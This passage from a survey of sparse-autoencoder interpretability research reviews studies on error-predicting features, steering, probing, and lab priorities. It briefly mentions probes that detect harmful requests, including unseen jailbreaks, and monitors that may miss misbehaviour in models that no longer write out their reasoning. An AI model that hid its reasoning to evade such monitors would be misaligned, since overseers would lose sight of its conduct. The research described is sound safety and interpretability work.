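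AUROC = 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6.

Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 answers are wrong. The feature fires on 300 of them, but also on 3,800 of the 9,500 right answers. Its correlation with wrong answers is highly statistically significant, but only 7% of the answers it fires on are wrong.

To test causation, we change the feature and let the rest of the model run on the result. If the feature has activation a on a token and decoder direction d, we replace the model's activation h with

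h′ = h + (τ − a)d,

where τ is the strength we want. This changes only the feature's own contribution and leaves everything else in place, including the part of h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Setting τ to zero is ablation, which tests whether the model was relying on the feature. Setting it high is steering, which shows what the feature can do at a strength it may never reach in ordinary text. Almost any large enough change to h affects the output, so both tests need a control in which we edit random features that are active on similar texts.

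A feature can predict errors without causing them. One that fires on obscure medical terms may predict wrong answers because the questions are hard, but removing it won't give the model the medical knowledge it lacks. Conversely, if a dense feature is equally active on every prompt, its activation can't be used to predict which answers are wrong, but removing the feature might make every answer wrong.

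### An audit of multiple-choice answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that predict errors also cause them. The researchers used the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B with eight Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, covering two layers and two widths per model. The questions came from eight collections, ranging from common sense to medicine. The researchers varied the prompt's wording, the order of the options and whether the model explained its answer, which produced about 1.47 million prompts.

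Classifiers using up to 1,000 SAE features at the last token of the prompt predicted which answers would be wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.715 on test questions. The average was only 0.569 when they used features from the question's own tokens.

To rank individual features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues fitted six probes for each combination of question collection, dictionary, answer format and place in the prompt. Some probes separated wrong answers from right ones. Others predicted the model's uncertainty or its margin, which is the score it gives the correct option's letter minus the score of the strongest wrong letter. Each probe nominated the features with the largest weights, up to 100 of them, and the feature at rank r earned

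Q / log₂(r + 1)

points, where Q measures the probe's accuracy on validation questions. For probes that separate two classes, Q is 2 × (AUROC − 0.5). A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore gave its top feature 0.5 points and its third feature 0.25. The researchers added up each feature's points over all the combinations, with penalties for features that seemed unreliable.

In multiple-choice prompts, a feature may simply respond to the letter A or to a style of brackets. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each feature depended on the correct option's letter, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording. They rejected features in the top fifth on any of these measures. They also required evidence from at least two question collections and a reasonably consistent direction of association.

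These filters reduced 81,304 ranked features to 2,205, and the researchers kept the best 300. They then calculated how far each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, pushed the output towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one. They kept the 55 features whose calculated effects were large or consistent. A separate search used only the text of the correct option and of the strongest wrong one, which requires knowing the answer. It narrowed 48,888 features to 1,100, then 300, then 22.

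### How many answers changed

The researchers edited one feature at a time on test questions not used in the selection. For each feature and setting, they took up to ten prompts on which the feature was most active. They set its activation to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table counts feature-prompt pairs, and a pair counts as changed if any of the five edits changed the answer in that way.

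| Features and edited tokens | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, last token | 500 | 1 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Random, last token | 1,990 | 10 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Selected, question | 4,222 | 6 | 6 | 0.16 |
| Random, question | 3,030 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Selected, options | 4,034 | 8 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Random, options | 2,679 | 7 | 2 | 0.16 |
| The 22 features, correct option | 1,361 | 2 | 4 | 0.13 |
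| The 22 features, strongest wrong option | 1,558 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues don't report how many of the 55 features changed at least one answer. But the table shows that editing these features corrected an answer in only 15 pairs, so at most 15 of them corrected any. At most two of the 22 did. Editing the 55 features also turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19 pairs, so it did not make the models more accurate overall.

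The selected features had slightly more influence than random ones when the researchers edited the question or the options. They moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146. If we count each of the five edits separately, the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Resampling the features suggested that this gap was not due to chance. But these percentages count an edit several times if it works at several strengths. If we count each pair once, the selected features corrected an answer in 14 of 8,256 pairs (0.17%) and the random ones in 8 of 5,709 (0.14%). At the last token, the selected features moved the margin less than random features.

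The direction of the effects was also unreliable. If an edit favoured the correct option under one wording or order of the options, it did so under another no more consistently than an edit to a random feature. This seriously weakens the case for calling any of these a "wrong answer feature".

The small number of corrected answers is only weak evidence that the features play no part in errors, because most wrong answers were wrong by a wide margin. The 1B model got about 56% of all answers wrong, and in 52.0% of all answers it gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 0.7. The correct letter then has a probability of at most 0.3, so its score is at least ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, below the wrong letter's. An average shift of 0.19 can't close that gap, even if it always favors the correct letter. Each feature might still contribute a little to an error that depends on many features.

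The audit also includes a version of *HalluSAE*, an earlier method that selects features by their calculated effect on the answer. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random features. Editing its features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about seven times as much as editing random ones, but didn't correct a larger share of wrong answers. About 95% of the features that the method's classifier used failed the test for shortcuts wherever they appeared. These features also fired far more often, on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the random ones. HalluSAE's features clearly influence the answer, but their influence doesn't explain why the answer is wrong.

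### Whether the effects of several features add up

Editing one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two features is enough for the model to get an answer right, so the score is 0 with neither and 1 with one or both. When both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so two separate ablations would suggest that neither matters. The best additive fit has a baseline of 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each feature. It predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with either one and 1.25 with both, which leaves a third of the variation in the score unexplained.

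In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this unexplained share in real models, mainly Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer. They removed random subsets of them, left the rest of the activation alone, and recorded the effect on simple behaviours such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. They fitted an additive description to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128.

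The additive description left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often only a little. In 18 main comparisons, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996. Effects were usually more additive in later layers, partly because fewer layers remain in which they can interact.

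As a control, Ma, Mei and Sala mixed the same 16 contributions into 16 other vectors with the same sum and span. The SAE's own directions had more nearly additive effects in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the SAE's directions left 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% for the mixed vectors. This is evidence that the learned directions are better units than arbitrary ones, a question that the earlier comparisons with partly random dictionaries left unresolved. But the control may be somewhat unfair. Removing an SAE feature sets its contribution to zero, while removing a mixed vector can make some contributions negative or larger than they were, and so produce activations that the model rarely encounters.

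Steering was much less predictable. The researchers took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, switched on 1,024 combinations of them, and measured the model's overall response on 1,400 exam questions. The additive description left 64% of the variation unexplained and ranked new combinations with a correlation of 0.59. Adding pairwise terms improved these figures to 39% and 0.78. If ten features each improve a behaviour slightly, we can't assume that switching on all ten will improve it ten times as much. Among six dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction quality had almost no relation to how well additive descriptions predicted the effects of combinations.

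### Steering compared with prompts and other directions

A feature that influences the output may still be a poor tool for controlling it. Wu and colleagues tested this in AxBench (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts for Gemma 2. They compared steering, fine-tuning and other methods with asking for the concept in the prompt. A language model judged whether each reply was fluent, answered the user and included the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that prompting and fine-tuning both did better than SAE steering. Four simpler methods also did better than the SAE at detecting concepts in synthetic texts, including prompting a language model and a logistic regression on the model's own activations.

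AxBench chose the feature to steer with by how well it detected the concept. This may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since the feature that best detects a concept is not always the one that best produces it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work. Better selection could narrow the gap, although writing a prompt is still easier than finding a feature.

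Comparing an SAE feature with another direction in the same activations is fairer. Xie compared steering Gemma 2 9B with single features and with the average difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction. Steering with the average difference made the chat model write JSON, a structured data format, in 98% of cases. The best JSON feature succeeded in 44%, less than the 67% from adding the word "JSON" to the prompt, and another feature with a JSON label never worked. For lowercase text the methods were close, at 96% for the average difference and 91% and 92% for two features whose labels seemed unrelated to lowercase.

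On maths problems, Xie found that SAE steering did better than steering with the average difference. Constant steering often made the model repeat a word, so Xie let the strength fade over the first few tokens. Steering mainly started the base models on a step-by-step solution, much as adding a suitable word to the prompt would. This is useful but poor evidence that the feature carries out the reasoning. Each result also comes from a single run.

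### Probing compared with the full activation

Concept detection offers a more direct comparison because a linear probe and an SAE can start from the same activations. The SAE computes its output from the activation, so that output can't contain information the activation lacks. With enough labelled examples, an SAE can help only if its features make the relevant information easier to pick out.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on SAE features on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also looked at cases with few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, where a short list of meaningful features might help most. SAE probes did best on some tasks, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

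*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they built a strong baseline. This is a reason to be careful with earlier successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists several, including SAE features that helped remove bias from a classifier and stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and their baselines varied in rigour.

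### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

An important negative result came from the team that built Gemma Scope. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE features could detect that a user wants help with something harmful. They expected probes on SAE features to do well on new kinds of prompts, because a probe on the full activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features might be less likely to.

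They trained probes on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The test set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. It also contained requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

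The ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of more than 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fit the training examples and did well on similar new prompts, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite.

The original Gemma Scope dictionary for this model was trained on ordinary documents, so the team continued its training on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them instead of the real activations scored about 0.002 lower on similar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the improved one.

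Smith and colleagues are unsure how general the lesson is. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it. Or the model may have a clear direction for harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. In either case, a count of "harmful intent features" would be a worse measure than the linear probe, which is easy to train if labelled examples are available.

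SAEs did help the team clean its data. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. The researchers corrected this and similar differences before comparing the probes, which also benefited the linear probe. Otherwise, it might have learned to rely on question marks too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such accidental patterns, such as examining the ordinary texts on which a linear probe scores highest.

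### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Probing, steering and making a model forget a subject all start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts we don't already know. To learn what makes people click on headlines, for example, we can turn each headline into SAE features, select the features that predict clicks and label them. A linear probe could also predict clicks, but it wouldn't provide a list of possible reasons.

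In tests, Movva and colleagues found that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers studying how Claude writes rhyming couplets found that, after a first line ending in "grab it", features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Interventions on the model supported the conclusion that it was planning the rhyme in advance.

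An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used only to suggest a concept, because we can then check for that concept directly in the texts, as Jiang and colleagues did with Grok-4's replies. Detectors and steering methods have no such second step, so any error in the feature makes them less reliable.

The distinction explains many of the published results, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. The simpler method that Kempf and colleagues tested for comparing language models also started without a chosen concept, and its hypotheses were about as accurate as the SAE's. Peng, Movva and colleagues also accept that tasks with known concepts, such as steering, may matter more to some people.

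If a claim is about a language model, the discovered features also have to be tested by intervening on the model. The headline study explains which texts people click on, so it doesn't matter whether the model that supplied the features uses them. The couplet study needed interventions because it makes a claim about Claude's own planning. The multiple-choice audit also used data to select from tens of thousands of features, and the best candidates gave little control over the answers.

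### Where the laboratories stand

After the harmful intent study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stress that one failed task would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and the few clear successes were mostly in narrow settings. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets.

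The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic SAE research is no longer a priority and says the team hopes others will find the dictionaries useful. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, describes a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where the team can measure progress.

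Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, an agenda that included its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Another is that the team needs to investigate cases where models have already misbehaved. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

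A more basic challenge comes from Goodfire, which released the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known early image model. With ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in language models with trillions of parameters, without first training a second network to untangle them. If this holds for Gemma and Llama, counts of active neurons could replace many counts of SAE features and would not depend on the choice of dictionary width, sparsity or seed.
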